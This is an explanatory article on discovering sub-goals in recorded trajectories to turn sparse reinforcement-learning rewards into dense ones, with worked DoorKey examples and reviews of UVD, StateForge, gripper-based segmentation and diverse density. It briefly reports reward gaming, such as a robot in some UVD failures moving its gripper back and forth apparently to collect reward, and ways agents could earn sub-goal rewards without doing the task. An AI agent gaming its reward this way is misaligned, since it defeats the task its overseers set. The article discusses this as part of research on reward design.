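# Discovering sub-goals in trajectories for dense reinforcement-learning rewards

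## Sparse rewards and what a sub-goal is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step, the agent is in some state and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and training changes the policy to increase the reward. In many long tasks, the agent receives a reward only at the end, and only if the whole task has succeeded. Researchers call such a reward sparse. Sub-goal methods try to make the reward dense by finding intermediate steps worth completing, often in recordings of earlier attempts, and rewarding the agent for each one it completes.

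A trajectory is the record of the states and actions in one attempt. It is called a rollout if the policy being trained produced it. The usual score for a trajectory is its return, the sum of its rewards with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) writes the return from the start as R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 on the hundredth step adds about 0.37 to the return.

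The return scores a whole trajectory, but training has to adjust individual actions. Working out which actions deserve credit for the result is the credit assignment problem. Many algorithms handle it using the advantage, which *MIRA* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) describes as how favourable an action is relative to the average action in the same state. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

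Much recent work does this with one of two algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict returns, and uses those predictions to compute each action's advantage. It also clips the update, so that moving an action's probability more than a set fraction away from its old value doesn't improve the training objective any further. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It runs the policy several times from the same starting point and computes each rollout's advantage by comparing its return with those of the rest of the group. *StructRL* (Yin, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of eight rollouts in its robot experiments.

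### A key, a door and a goal

DoorKey is a small grid world in which an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green square. According to the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page, the agent can turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up an object or toggle whatever is in front of it, which is how it opens the door. The agent receives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit) if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the agent gets no reward for picking up the key or unlocking the door alone.

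Take an invented layout on a 5 × 5 grid with wall all round the edge. More wall down the middle column leaves two rooms, each one tile wide and three tall. Call the tiles of the left room L1 to L3 from top to bottom, and those of the right room R1 to R3. A locked door, D, stands between L2 and R2. The agent starts on L1 facing right, the key lies on L3, the goal is R3, and the limit is 100 steps. Here is a successful attempt, trajectory A:

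| Step | Action | Agent's tile afterwards | Key | Door | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | turn right | L1 | on the floor | locked | 0 |
| 2 | forward | L2 | on the floor | locked | 0 |
| 3 | pick up | L2 | held | locked | 0 |
| 4 | turn left | L2 | held | locked | 0 |
| 5 | toggle | L2 | held | open | 0 |
| 6 | forward | D | held | open | 0 |
| 7 | forward | R2 | held | open | 0 |
| 8 | turn right | R2 | held | open | 0 |
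| 9 | forward | R3 (goal) | held | open | 0.919 |

Two more trajectories, B and C, fail. In B, the agent repeats the first seven steps, then turns the wrong way, walks up to R1 and bumps against the wall until time runs out. In C, it spins on L1 for all 100 steps. Both score zero, although B was one turn and one step from the goal. Yin and colleagues describe the same problem in robot training, where a rollout that completes everything except the last step gets the same reward as one that fails early.

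In GRPO, if all eight rollouts in a group fail, every return equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the batch. If one rollout is A and the other seven fail, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives every action in A an advantage of about +2.6 and every action in the failures about −0.4. Any wasted moves in A would have received +2.6 too. Training also discourages B's agent from picking up the key and opening the door exactly as much as it discourages C's agent from spinning.

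PPO can in principle do better, because a good critic would give the far side of the door a higher value than the near side. But the critic can only learn this from rollouts that reached the reward. Nourzad and Joe-Wong note that early in training the critic tends to give nearly uniform values, so most advantages are close to zero or mostly noise.

Some robot results are consistent with this. Yin and colleagues tested GR00T-N1.5, a robot-control model already trained on human demonstrations, with and without further training on a sparse outcome reward. With the further training, its success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.3% on kitchen tasks of 800 to 1,000 steps, but fell from 27.9% to 25.1% on tasks of 1,400 to 2,900 steps. A second model, π0.5, gained two to three percentage points at every task length, so length can't be the whole explanation.

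The obvious fix is to reward the steps in between. In *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026) built a version of DoorKey with dense rewards. The agent earns 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.4 for unlocking the door and 1 for reaching the goal. It also earns 0.01 for each tile it moves closer to the next of these targets and loses 0.01 for each tile it moves away. Without discounting, A now scores 1.64, B scores 0.62 and C still scores 0. This ranking is sensible, but people who understood the puzzle chose the sub-goals and reward values by hand.

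### What counts as a sub-goal

To find sub-goals without that kind of help, a method needs a definition of a sub-goal. Researchers have used several definitions, which agree on easy cases but not on harder ones.

Some methods look for states that successful trajectories share. Klissarov and colleagues trace one version to a 2001 method by Amy McGovern and Andrew Barto, who scored each state by how much more likely it was to lie on a successful trajectory than on a failed one. "Door open" would score well in DoorKey, since every success passes through it and few clumsy failures do. The comparison with failures is needed because every success also contains the starting state, which is no achievement. This definition requires attempts labelled as successes and failures, and the sub-goals it identifies can change as the policy improves and near misses like B become common.

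Others define a sub-goal as a bottleneck in the environment, a small set of states the agent must pass through to reach a larger region, such as a doorway between rooms. Song (2024), in *Probabilistic World Modeling with Asymmetric Distance Measure*, looks for states that only a handful of paths lead through, and adds that whether a state is a sub-goal depends on where the agent starts. For example, a theme-park entrance is a sub-goal for a visitor who is entering and needs a ticket, but not for one who is leaving.

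*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) defines a bottleneck exactly, using a graph in which every state is a point and every possible move is an arrow. A bottleneck is a smallest set of arrows whose removal cuts all routes from the starting states to the goal.

This definition gives some odd results in DoorKey. In the narrow rooms above, picking up the key counts as a bottleneck because the agent can do it from only one tile. The agent's first step forward also counts, because the left room is a corridor. If that room is wide enough for the agent to reach the key from more than one side, the smallest cut is a single move at the door. Picking up the key is then no longer a bottleneck, though the task still requires it.

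*Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines a sub-goal more loosely, as a state or set of related states that is a few actions from a reward or tends to be on the way to one. All of the right-hand room would meet this definition.

Another approach is to place sub-goals where the agent's behaviour changes, regardless of success or layout. *Learning High-level Representations from Demonstrations* (2018) models a demonstration as a series of hidden modes, each with its own simple rule for how the state evolves, to find where one mode switches to another. In trajectory A, a switch might occur after step 3, when the agent stops heading for the key and starts heading for the door. This method doesn't require anyone to label the trajectory a success. However, it also doesn't require a change in behaviour to matter for the task, so a hesitation or detour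 can count as a sub-goal.

Yin and colleagues instead start with a condition that a program can test. Their sub-goals must pass two checks. It must be possible to tell from the environment's state whether the agent has completed the sub-goal, and completing it must be progress towards the task. For a robot packing lunch, "approach the box" fails the first check because it is hard to tell reliably when the robot has approached. "Open the gripper" fails the second because a gripper also opens in failed attempts. Order also matters, so closing the box before the food is inside brings no reward. In DoorKey the tests are trivial because the grid records the door's state as 0 for open, 1 for closed and 2 for locked.

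A sub-goal can be seen as either a state or a change from one state to another. *Learning from Trajectories via Subgoal Discovery* (2019) divides all states into groups that trajectories visit in a fixed order, and treats an action as moving the agent from one sub-goal to another when it takes the agent from one group to the next. The groups in DoorKey could be "no key", "key held, door locked" and "door open", with crossings at steps 3 and 5. This view is convenient for assigning rewards because a crossing happens at a definite step, whereas an agent can stay in a state for any number of steps.

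### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

The word "intrinsic" can describe either where a sub-goal comes from or where its reward comes from. In the first sense, a sub-goal is intrinsic if a method found it in the data and no person specified it. Papers more often call such sub-goals "discovered".

The second, established sense concerns reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes extrinsic reward as coming from outside and relating directly to the task, while intrinsic reward encourages generally useful behaviour such as exploration. Training commonly uses a weighted sum of the two. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is stricter and counts a reward as intrinsic only if the learner can compute it from what it observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden properties of the environment.

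A reward can come from inside the learner and still be extrinsic. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) gives the example of hunger, which arises inside an animal but drives it towards an outcome in the world. Most sub-goal rewards look similar, since the learner may generate them itself but does so to serve an outside task.

The two senses vary independently. *Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series* (2025) describes an earlier system, h-DQN, that played the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A human expert supplied the sub-goals, such as keys and doors, and the system generated its own rewards for reaching them. In the dense DoorKey, people also chose the sub-goals, but the environment provides the rewards. Yin and colleagues' method is harder to classify because a language model proposes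 the sub-goals and a program checks them against the simulator's internal state, which the robot's own observations may not include.

### When necessary steps earn nothing

*Laser Learning Environment* (2024) introduced the term "zero-incentive dynamics" for environments in which getting through the bottlenecks, the steps needed to complete the task, earns no reward. This is more specific than reward simply being rare. The paper also distinguishes it from credit assignment, which concerns the learner's ability to trace a reward back to an action. Zero-incentive dynamics is a property of the environment, and ordinary DoorKey has it.

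Sparsity is usually measured by the share of possible moves that are rewarded. Molinghen and Lenaerts first challenged this measure with a small grid of 101 possible moves, three of them rewarded. They then disabled up to four of the unrewarded moves, which raised the density of reward from 3 in 101 to as much as 3 in 97, but an agent exploring at random reached the exit less often. Removing useful moves would make any maze harder, so the result shows only that reward density can fail as a measure of difficulty.

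Molinghen and Lenaerts ran their main experiment in a cooperative grid world where coloured laser beams block the way. An agent can stand in a beam of its own colour to let the others pass, but a beam of another colour kills it. Collecting a gem or reaching the exit gives a reward of 1, dying gives −1, and crossing a laser gives 0. They trained five algorithms on a map with four agents and three lasers, for four million steps each, with 16 random seeds. Two of them, MASER and HAVEN, were designed to use sub-goals, but neither did better than VDN, a simpler general-purpose method that earlier work had shown to fail on this map. When crossing a laser was also rewarded, all five learned to finish the task.

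Molinghen and Lenaerts suspect that MASER and HAVEN identify only sub-goals that are already rewarded. This is plausible at least for MASER, which picks sub-goals by their expected return.

The third experiment varied when the reward arrived. On a smaller map with two lasers, VDN agents received a reward for each first crossing, either immediately or after a delay of one to four steps. The number of rewards stayed the same, but results over 30 seeds improved as the delay got shorter. Agents with an immediate reward also learned much faster than agents with none. However, the method gave agents an extra input recording how long ago they had crossed each laser, and if the unrewarded agents lacked it, some of the gain may come from the added information. This wouldn't affect the comparison between delays.

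Molinghen and Lenaerts conclude that no countermeasure exists, but two sub-goal methods on one map are too little evidence for that. People had also specified the sub-goals in the rewarded versions. Their narrower point, that methods comparing successes with failures need some successes, seems harder to dispute. On the laser map, the agents produced too few to compare. A method that looks for sub-goals in trajectories therefore needs a source of initial successes, perhaps human demonstrations or an easier version of the task, or else it must get its sub-goals from another source, such as language.

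Turning trajectories into dense rewards takes four steps. The first is to cut each trajectory into segments, which in trajectory A would put boundaries after steps 3 and 5. The second is to group the segments that serve the same purpose and name each group, such as "fetch the key". The third is to test whether the agent has completed the sub-goal in a new rollout. The fourth is to reward completion, ideally without teaching the agent to collect these rewards and neglect the task.

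## Finding boundaries where the state changes

The simplest way to segment a trajectory is to compare each state with the one before it and put a boundary wherever something relevant has changed. This can work on a single trajectory without labels, but it is hard to decide which changes are relevant.

### Comparing one state with the next

When an environment stores its state as named values, such as a player's inventory or the fields of a database, the comparison takes a few lines of code. DoorKey stores the agent's tile and direction, the position of the key, and whether the door is open, closed or locked. In trajectory A, the successful attempt, the agent moves, turns or uses an object at every step, so at least one of these values always changes. Comparing the whole state would put a boundary after each of the nine steps. Comparing only the key and the door gives the two boundaries after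 steps 3 and 5.

This method still relies on a person to decide to leave out the tile and direction. But it requires less human input than the hand-written rewards in the dense version of DoorKey, because nobody has to specify that the key comes before the door or how much each is worth. The comparison also doesn't depend on whether the agent succeeds. Trajectory B, which failed one turn and one step from the goal, gets the same two boundaries as A, while trajectory C, in which the agent only spins, gets none.

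### Watching the gripper

A robot's recordings rarely include such a tidy list of values, but they usually include whether the gripper is open or closed, which is a surprisingly good substitute. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris, 2020) explains why by describing manipulation as a series of modes, within each of which the robot and the objects move smoothly. The mode often switches when the robot makes or breaks contact with something, and the conditions for a switch often correspond to sub-goals. For example, a cup stays where it is until the gripper closes on it, and then it moves with the hand.

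*Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) defines a gripper event as any step at which the open-or-close command differs from the previous step's. The method also records when a drawer or door opens or closes, since a robot can push a drawer shut without changing its grip.

*Learning Semantic Atomic Skills for Multi-Task Robotic Manipulation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AtomSkill, a system that treats each change in the gripper's state as a keyframe, where one skill ends and the next begins. For the instruction "put rubbish in bin", the keyframes separate grasping the rubbish from placing it in the bin, and a vision-language model then labels the two segments. AtomSkill succeeded in 74.2% of attempts on twelve simulated tasks, compared with 68.6% for the best alternative. The system has several other new components, so this result is only weak evidence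 about the boundaries themselves.

Gripper readings are messier than a command that flips between two values, so Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CycleVLA*, clean them up to segment demonstrations from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks. They measure how much the gripper's width changes over a four-step window, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the change is larger than a threshold, they label the step −1 for closing or +1 for opening, and otherwise 0 for idle. They repeat this with three thresholds (0.028, 0.030 and 0.032), average the three labels and round the result. For example, if the gripper narrows by 0.031, the labels are −1, −1 and 0. Their average, −0.67, rounds to −1, so the step counts as closing.

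This vote always gives the same result as using the 0.030 threshold alone, because a change that passes any two of the thresholds must pass 0.030. The filter that follows probably matters more. Ma and colleagues relabel an idle stretch between two closing (or two opening) stretches to match them if it is shorter than the two combined. For example, three steps of closing, two idle and three more of closing become a single run of eight closing steps.

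A language model separately proposes a list of subtasks. If there are as many subtasks as gripper segments, the method pairs them in order. Otherwise, the language model chooses the boundaries using a summary of the arm's movements.

To measure the errors, five people reviewed the boundaries in 40 demonstrations and corrected them where necessary:

| LIBERO task suite | Average error (steps) | Relative error |
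|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 4.2 | 3.9% |
| Object | 3.5 | 2.5% |
| Goal | 8.0 | 5.8% |
| Long | 7.2 | 3.0% |
| Average | 5.7 | 3.8% |

Ma and colleagues attribute the larger errors on the Goal suite to less distinct gripper changes and more rotation.

The percentages probably make the predicted boundaries look more accurate than they are. An error of 5.7 steps is 3.8% of about 150 steps, which suggests that the percentage is relative to a whole trajectory rather than one subtask. In a trajectory with four subtasks, the same error would be about 15% of the average subtask. The reviewers also started from the predicted boundaries, which may have biased their corrections towards those predictions.

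It is unclear how much an error of this size would harm a reward. In Molinghen and Lenaerts's laser experiments, agents learned more slowly when rewards arrived even a few steps late, but a step in a grid world covers much more of the task than a step of a robot arm. A boundary that is too early could be worse than one that is too late, because the robot might earn a reward for closing its gripper before it has grasped anything.

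Noise can also create false boundaries. A reading that hovers around a threshold will cross it many times, and each crossing looks like a new event. *SPARC* (2026) prevents this with hysteresis, using one threshold to enter a state and another to leave it. For example, the gripper might count as closed once its width falls below 0.3, and as open again only once it rises above 0.5. *SPARC* also adapts its minimum grasp duration to the demonstration, so that it can discard accidental closures without losing real grasps in tasks where grasps are quick.

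### Hidden modes

A gripper signal only reveals switches that involve the gripper. A more general approach is to infer the modes from the motion itself, as *Learning High-level Representations from Demonstrations* does. If the next step is in mode k, the next state is

x(t+1) = A_k · x(t) + b_k + noise

where A_k and b_k are numbers (or matrices and vectors, if the state has several variables) that belong to that mode.

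Suppose a robot hand's height above a table, in centimetres, is 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, 3, 5, 7, 9. On the way down, each height is half the previous one, so A = 0.5 and b = 0. On the way up, each height is 2 cm more than the previous one, so A = 1 and b = 2. No single rule of this form fits the whole sequence, but two rules fit it perfectly, with a switch at 1 cm, presumably where the hand picked something up. An algorithm given only the heights has to find the rules and the switch together.

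Transition State Clustering, an algorithm by Sanjay Krishnan and colleagues, finds the switches in several demonstrations and keeps those that recur, to filter out switches caused by hesitations and detours. *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery* (2021) notes that the method relies on demonstrators performing the actions in a partly consistent order.

*Learning High-level Representations from Demonstrations* tested the algorithm's sub-goals in two environments. The first was the opening room of Montezuma's Revenge, with ten demonstrations. The algorithm identified several positions in the room, and obtaining the key, as sub-goals. Each sub-goal had its own policy, trained with a reward for getting closer and a large bonus for arriving, while a higher-level policy chose which sub-goal to pursue next. The system reached human-level scores in 2 million training steps, well ahead of ordinary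 deep Q-learning. However, the algorithm received the agent's position and whether the agent had the key, instead of the screen image. People had chosen these variables as the ones that mattered most for reward.

The second environment was a maze that a simulated four-legged robot needs at least about 1,200 actions to cross. PPO never solved the maze alone, but it did with two discovered sub-goals and a higher-level policy. The 15 demonstrations came from controllers that the researchers had trained using their own sub-goals, so the algorithm may have just recovered the sub-goals they had put into the data.

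Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016) also used these segments to produce rewards. Their method, *SWIRL*, builds on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain a demonstrator's behaviour. It segments the demonstrations at switches that occur consistently, then infers a local reward function for each segment. The agent then learns a policy that works through these rewards in sequence.

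The sequence matters because, as *HIRL* (2016) points out, rewarding the end of each segment does not enforce the order. In DoorKey, an agent could collect a reward for standing in front of the door by walking straight there without the key. *HIRL*, a forerunner of *SWIRL*, solves this by adding the current subtask to the state, so that the same position can bring a reward at one stage but not at another. One of its examples is a car that has to pull up before backing into a space. If the car pulls up inaccurately, it may miss the space, but this only becomes clear later.

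Transition State Clustering needs repeated demonstrations of a task, but general change-point methods such as CUSUM can work on a single trajectory. CUSUM adds up how far a signal has drifted from its usual level and reports a change when the total is large enough. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) warns that a statistically detectable boundary isn't necessarily a usable one. Many robot policies choose several actions at once, called a chunk, and a change point can fall in the middle of a chunk. *IMPACT-VLA* studies which inputs influenced a robot's behaviour, but rewards face a similar limit. If the policy chose ten actions together from one camera image, knowing that the fourth completed a sub-goal doesn't help much in judging the other nine.

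### Working backwards through a video

All of these methods need readings from the robot or the environment. *Universal Visual Decomposer* (UVD; Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) finds sub-goals from video alone. It uses an existing image encoder, a network that turns each frame into an embedding. The most suitable encoders were trained on short videos of people completing simple tasks. In such a video, the distance between the current frame's embedding and the final frame's embedding tends to shrink steadily.

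In a longer video with several subtasks, the distance to the final frame doesn't shrink steadily, and UVD uses the exceptions to find boundaries. Within one subtask that ends at a goal frame g, each frame should be at least as far from g as the frame after it:

d(frame s, g) ≥ d(frame s+1, g)

UVD starts with the last frame of the video as the goal and works backwards. It measures each frame's distance to the goal in the embedding space of a pretrained visual encoder, and expects this distance to grow as it moves back through the video. The first frame where the distance shrinks instead becomes the previous sub-goal. UVD then discards everything after that frame, measures distances again from the new sub-goal, and repeats until it reaches the beginning.

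Here is an invented video of seven frames, in which a robot opens a microwave and then moves a kettle:

| Frame | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to frame 6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Distance to frame 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | | | | |

As UVD steps backwards from frame 6, the distance to that frame rises from 0 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, as expected. At frame 2 it drops to 0.6, so frame 2, where the microwave is open, becomes a sub-goal. Measured from frame 2, the distances to earlier frames keep rising, from 0 to 0.3 and 0.5, so UVD stops with frames 2 and 6 as the sub-goals.

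A small error could easily have changed this result. If noise had lowered the distance at frame 4 from 0.5 to 0.15, UVD would have stopped there and made frame 4 a sub-goal. Zhang and colleagues therefore smooth the distances by averaging each with its neighbours, and require at least 20 steps between sub-goals. Even so, the method split one 23-second video into 16 sub-goals.

The reward uses the same distances. At each step, the agent receives the drop in distance to its current sub-goal:

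reward = d(current frame, sub-goal) − d(next frame, sub-goal)

If an agent heading for frame 2 reduces its distance from 0.5 to 0.3, it earns 0.2. If it then backs away to 0.4, it loses 0.1. Once it gets close enough, the next sub-goal becomes the target. In training, Zhang and colleagues divide the distances by the gap between consecutive sub-goals, so that each stage starts at about 1. They multiply the drop in distance by 5, add 3 when the agent comes within 0.2 of a sub-goal, and add another 6 for the final one. The agent therefore earns 4 to 5 points for progress through an intermediate stage and 3 for completing it.

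They tested this reward with PPO in FrankaKitchen, a simulated kitchen with a robot arm. The robot had to open a microwave, move a kettle, flip a light switch and slide a cabinet door, guided by one video without any record of the actions. The baseline used the same kind of reward but measured every distance to the last frame. Each result comes from three training runs:

| Image encoder | Reward | Average success | Best run | Average share of stages completed |
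|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIP | distance to last frame | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| VIP | UVD sub-goals | 65% | 100% | 75% |
| R3M | distance to last frame | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| R3M | UVD sub-goals | 64.9% | 100% | 82% |

The difference is large, though the results vary a lot between runs. With each encoder, one run succeeded every time, so the other two must have averaged slightly under 50%. In some failures, the robot moved its gripper back and forth, apparently to collect reward.

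The experiment shows that intermediate goals help, but not that UVD put them in the right places, because the baseline had none. Separate experiments in which the robot imitated demonstrations give better evidence on placement. In those, randomly chosen sub-goal frames worked less well than UVD's, especially when the robot had to do the tasks in an unfamiliar order. Frames from the ends of human-defined subtasks beat UVD's in unfamiliar orders only with the larger of two policy networks, so boundaries that make sense to people aren't necessarily the most useful ones for training.

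More recent work replaces the fixed encoder with networks trained on the trajectories. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2026) looks for change points in two signals. It uses 71 successful demonstrations of three tasks in the same kitchen, each labeled by task.

The first signal is how specific the robot's behaviour is to one task. A network learns a small set of codes, one or more for each task, and compares every step with them. Steps that move the kettle occur in only one of the three tasks and lie close to one code, while steps that open the microwave occur in all three and lie about equally close to several. The entropy, which measures how evenly the match is spread over the codes, is therefore low for the kettle and high for the microwave. A standard change-point algorithm then finds where the entropy jumps.

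Entropy can't separate two shared skills that come one after the other, such as opening the microwave and flipping the light switch. To separate them, the method trains a second network to reconstruct short windows of the trajectory. The network's error tends to spike when the robot switches to something new, and each spike is a possible boundary. The method then removes boundaries between neighbouring segments that fall in the same cluster.

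Compared with UVD, this approach can use information that isn't visible in an image, but it needs many demonstrations and their task labels. It also forces all demonstrations of a task into the same order of skills, which would be a problem if there were several good ways to do the task. The researchers trained a classifier on the resulting boundaries to recognise when a skill was ending. It was 93.7% accurate, allowing four steps on either side, but high accuracy is easier to reach here because most steps aren't near the end of a skill and are easy to classify. The researchers used the segments for imitation, so the effect on reinforcement learning is untested.

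### Scoring only the net change

A reward can also use state changes without any boundaries. *StateForge* (Fei, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to complete long tasks with software tools, for example by looking up a customer and cancelling a booking. It compares the states at the start and end of a rollout and checks the difference against a list of required changes.

To produce the list, they run a sequence of tool calls that works and record what is different afterwards. They then generate a task description from these changes. An audit checks that the list includes every change the description asks for, and that every change on the list is either requested or an unavoidable consequence of the request. The agent sees only the description, and it can use any sequence of calls it likes. Its reward for the task is

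M / (N + U)

where N is the number of required changes, M is the number it made correctly, and U is a penalty for unwanted changes that remain at the end.

Suppose an agent has to cancel two bookings, update Alice's address and add a note to her account. It does everything except add the note, but also changes Bob's address. Then N = 4, M = 3 and U = 1, and the reward is 3/5 = 0.6. If it had left Bob's address alone, it would have scored 3/4 = 0.75. If it had added the note but still changed Bob's address, it would have scored 4/5 = 0.8. To score 1, it would have had to make all four required changes and no others.

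The penalty depends on the size of the unwanted change. Creating an unnecessary record with two simple fields adds 2 to U, while changing a list adds 1 regardless of its length. If the agent sets Alice's address incorrectly, it gets no credit for that change but no extra penalty.

The same formula would help with the DoorKey trajectories. If the required changes are holding the key, opening the door and being on the goal tile, A scores 1, B scores 2/3 and C scores 0. GRPO could then learn from a group of only failures like B and C. But every action in B would still get the same credit, so the formula gives partial credit for the outcome rather than a dense reward.

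Fei and colleagues built 1,697 tasks, with an average of 69 tool calls each. They trained two sizes of the language model Qwen3.5 on demonstrations, and then with GRPO. State changes made up 90% of the reward, and correctly formatted tool calls made up the rest. The models then took three benchmarks, which cover customer service (τ²-Bench), shopping within constraints (DeepPlanning Shopping) and tool use over several turns (BFCL-v3 Multi-Turn). The scores are percentages:

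| Benchmark | Model size | Before training | After demonstrations | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 4B | 84.4 | 85.3 | 91.2 |
| τ²-Bench | 9B | 88.9 | 90.6 | 91.7 |
| DeepPlanning Shopping | 4B | 35.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 |
| DeepPlanning Shopping | 9B | 40.8 | 45.8 | 46.7 |
| BFCL-v3 Multi-Turn | 4B | 25.3 | 27.0 | 27.3 |
| BFCL-v3 Multi-Turn | 9B | 25.0 | 26.6 | 26.8 |

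Reinforcement learning helped the smaller model a lot on customer service, but added less than one point for either model on the other two benchmarks. Fei and colleagues' ablation varies the demonstrations but not the reward, so it doesn't show whether M/(N + U) works better than simply rewarding an exact match.

### When state changes mislead

Comparing only the initial and final states misses changes that are later undone. One of the *StateForge* tasks involves removing Wi-Fi from a hotel's list of amenities and then putting it back. The list ends up the same as before, so an agent that skipped both steps would lose nothing for that part of the task. Comparing consecutive states has the opposite problem, because it can count too many changes. In DoorKey, toggling an open door closes it, so an agent that kept toggling would create a new boundary every time. If the detector records the direction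 of each change, it can ignore closings, but it would still count every opening. Counting only the first opening fixes this for DoorKey, but not for a task that requires opening the same door twice.

Other useful steps give the agent information without changing its environment. Kroemer and colleagues give the example of pulling on a door to make sure it is locked. If it is, the door stays as it was and only the robot's knowledge changes. In the hotel task, the agent had to look up a customer's searches, a city and a ranking before it knew which hotel to edit, and none of these look-ups changed the database. A detector could count the information an agent has gathered as part of the state, but it would then need to tell useful look-ups from pointless ones.

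Tasks that progress continuously are also a problem. Zhu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide a task such as spreading sauce, where the gripper may hold the same tool throughout. UVD might handle such tasks better because it rewards gradual progress, as long as its encoder can distinguish a little sauce from a lot. Zhang and colleagues tested UVD only on manipulation tasks where everything relevant was visible to the camera, and they caution that its sub-goals may be less meaningful in navigation.

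A threshold that suits one set of trajectories may not suit another. The human demonstrations in FrankaKitchen took over 200 steps, so a minimum of 20 steps between sub-goals was reasonable. But the best agents trained with UVD finished all four tasks in as few as 90 steps, or about 22 per task. UVD often separates reaching for an object from moving it, and at that speed each phase would last only about 11 steps. Using the same minimum to find new sub-goals in the agent's own rollouts would miss many of them.

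The most basic problem is that a change can be obvious without being important. In the kitchen experiment, the agents rewarded for approaching the last frame often learned to slide the cabinet and then got stuck, because moving the cabinet changed the image more than anything else. *SVA-WAM* (2026) filters out irrelevant changes by having people review every frame where the gripper opens or closes and keep only those that complete a subtask. A single recording often doesn't contain enough information to make that judgement. If a robot knocks over a cup on its way to the microwave, both the fallen cup and the open microwave are lasting changes, and the recording doesn't show that only one was necessary. Other successful attempts would, because the microwave would be open in all of them and the cup would usually still be standing.

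## Finding sub-goals that many trajectories share

Comparing several trajectories can separate necessary steps from accidents such as the knocked-over cup.

### States on every successful path

McGovern and Barto (2001) made this comparison with a measure called diverse density. It comes from multiple-instance learning, where each label applies to a whole collection of items, called a bag. Here each trajectory is a bag of states. A successful trajectory presumably contains a sub-goal, but its label doesn't show which state that is. A state has a high diverse density if it lies in or near every successful trajectory and far from the failed ones.

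A simplified version scores a state by multiplying one factor per trajectory. A successful trajectory contributes 0.9 if it contains the state and 0.1 if it doesn't, and a failed one contributes the reverse. Suppose there are three successful DoorKey trajectories and two failures, B and C. In B, the agent opens the door but then takes a wrong turn, and in C, it spins on its starting tile.

| State | Score with three successes and C | Score after adding B |
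|---|---|---|
| Door open | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Starting state | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| Goal | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Adding B cuts the door's score tenfold, because the measure counts a near miss against everything the agent did on the way. The goal keeps its high score but is useless as an intermediate step, so people have to exclude the states around the goal by hand.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Subgoal Discovery for Hierarchical Dialogue Policy Learning*, avoid the near-miss problem by using only successes. They illustrate the idea with three trajectories:

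- s0, s1, **s4**, s6, **s9**, s10, **s13**
- s0, s2, **s4**, s7, **s9**, s11, **s13**
- s0, s3, **s4**, s8, **s9**, s12, **s13**

After the start, the only states common to all three trajectories are s4, s9 and s13. Tang and colleagues call these states hubs and use them as sub-goals.

Their real data consisted of conversations in which an agent booked a flight and a hotel. To find hubs in these conversations, they trained one network to predict the next state within a segment until the segment ends. A second network takes the conversation so far as input and selects, roughly, one of four learned vectors to start the next segment. Training maximises the probability of the recorded trajectories, summed over every way of cutting them into at most four segments. Since so little information about the past crosses a boundary, this presumably favours cuts where the next steps don't depend much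 on how the agent got there.

The training data were 1,634 successful conversations by a hand-written agent that succeeded only 32.2% of the time. A new agent earned a reward for completing each discovered sub-goal. It succeeded in 64.6% of simulated conversations, compared with 64.9% for an agent with human-defined sub-goals and 44.4% for one with none. In 196 conversations with ten people, the two agents with sub-goals had similar success rates, but people rated the one with human-defined sub-goals higher. Tang and colleagues suggest that the discovered sub-goals ended less predictably.

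### Clusters and outliers

Clustering can find sub-goals without any successful trajectories. The k-means algorithm starts with K cluster centres, assigns each recorded state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving. *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* combines k-means with outlier detection, which finds steps with an unusually large reward or state change. The outliers and the cluster centres become sub-goals.

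The researchers first tested this in a grid of four rooms, where reaching a key earned 10 points and then reaching a lock earned 40. After 100 episodes of random movement, the outliers were the key and the lock. With four clusters (K = 4), the cluster centres were close to the middles of the rooms, and the doorways lay on the borders between clusters. With eight, one room contained three centres and another only one. Agents learned about equally well with four, six or eight clusters, probably because entering any part of a cluster counted as reaching it. After about 40,000 episodes, these agents succeeded every time, while an ordinary agent got stuck near the key.

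However, the environment already rewarded the agent for reaching the key. In DoorKey, picking up the key earns nothing, so unusual rewards would reveal only the goal, and only once the agent had reached it.

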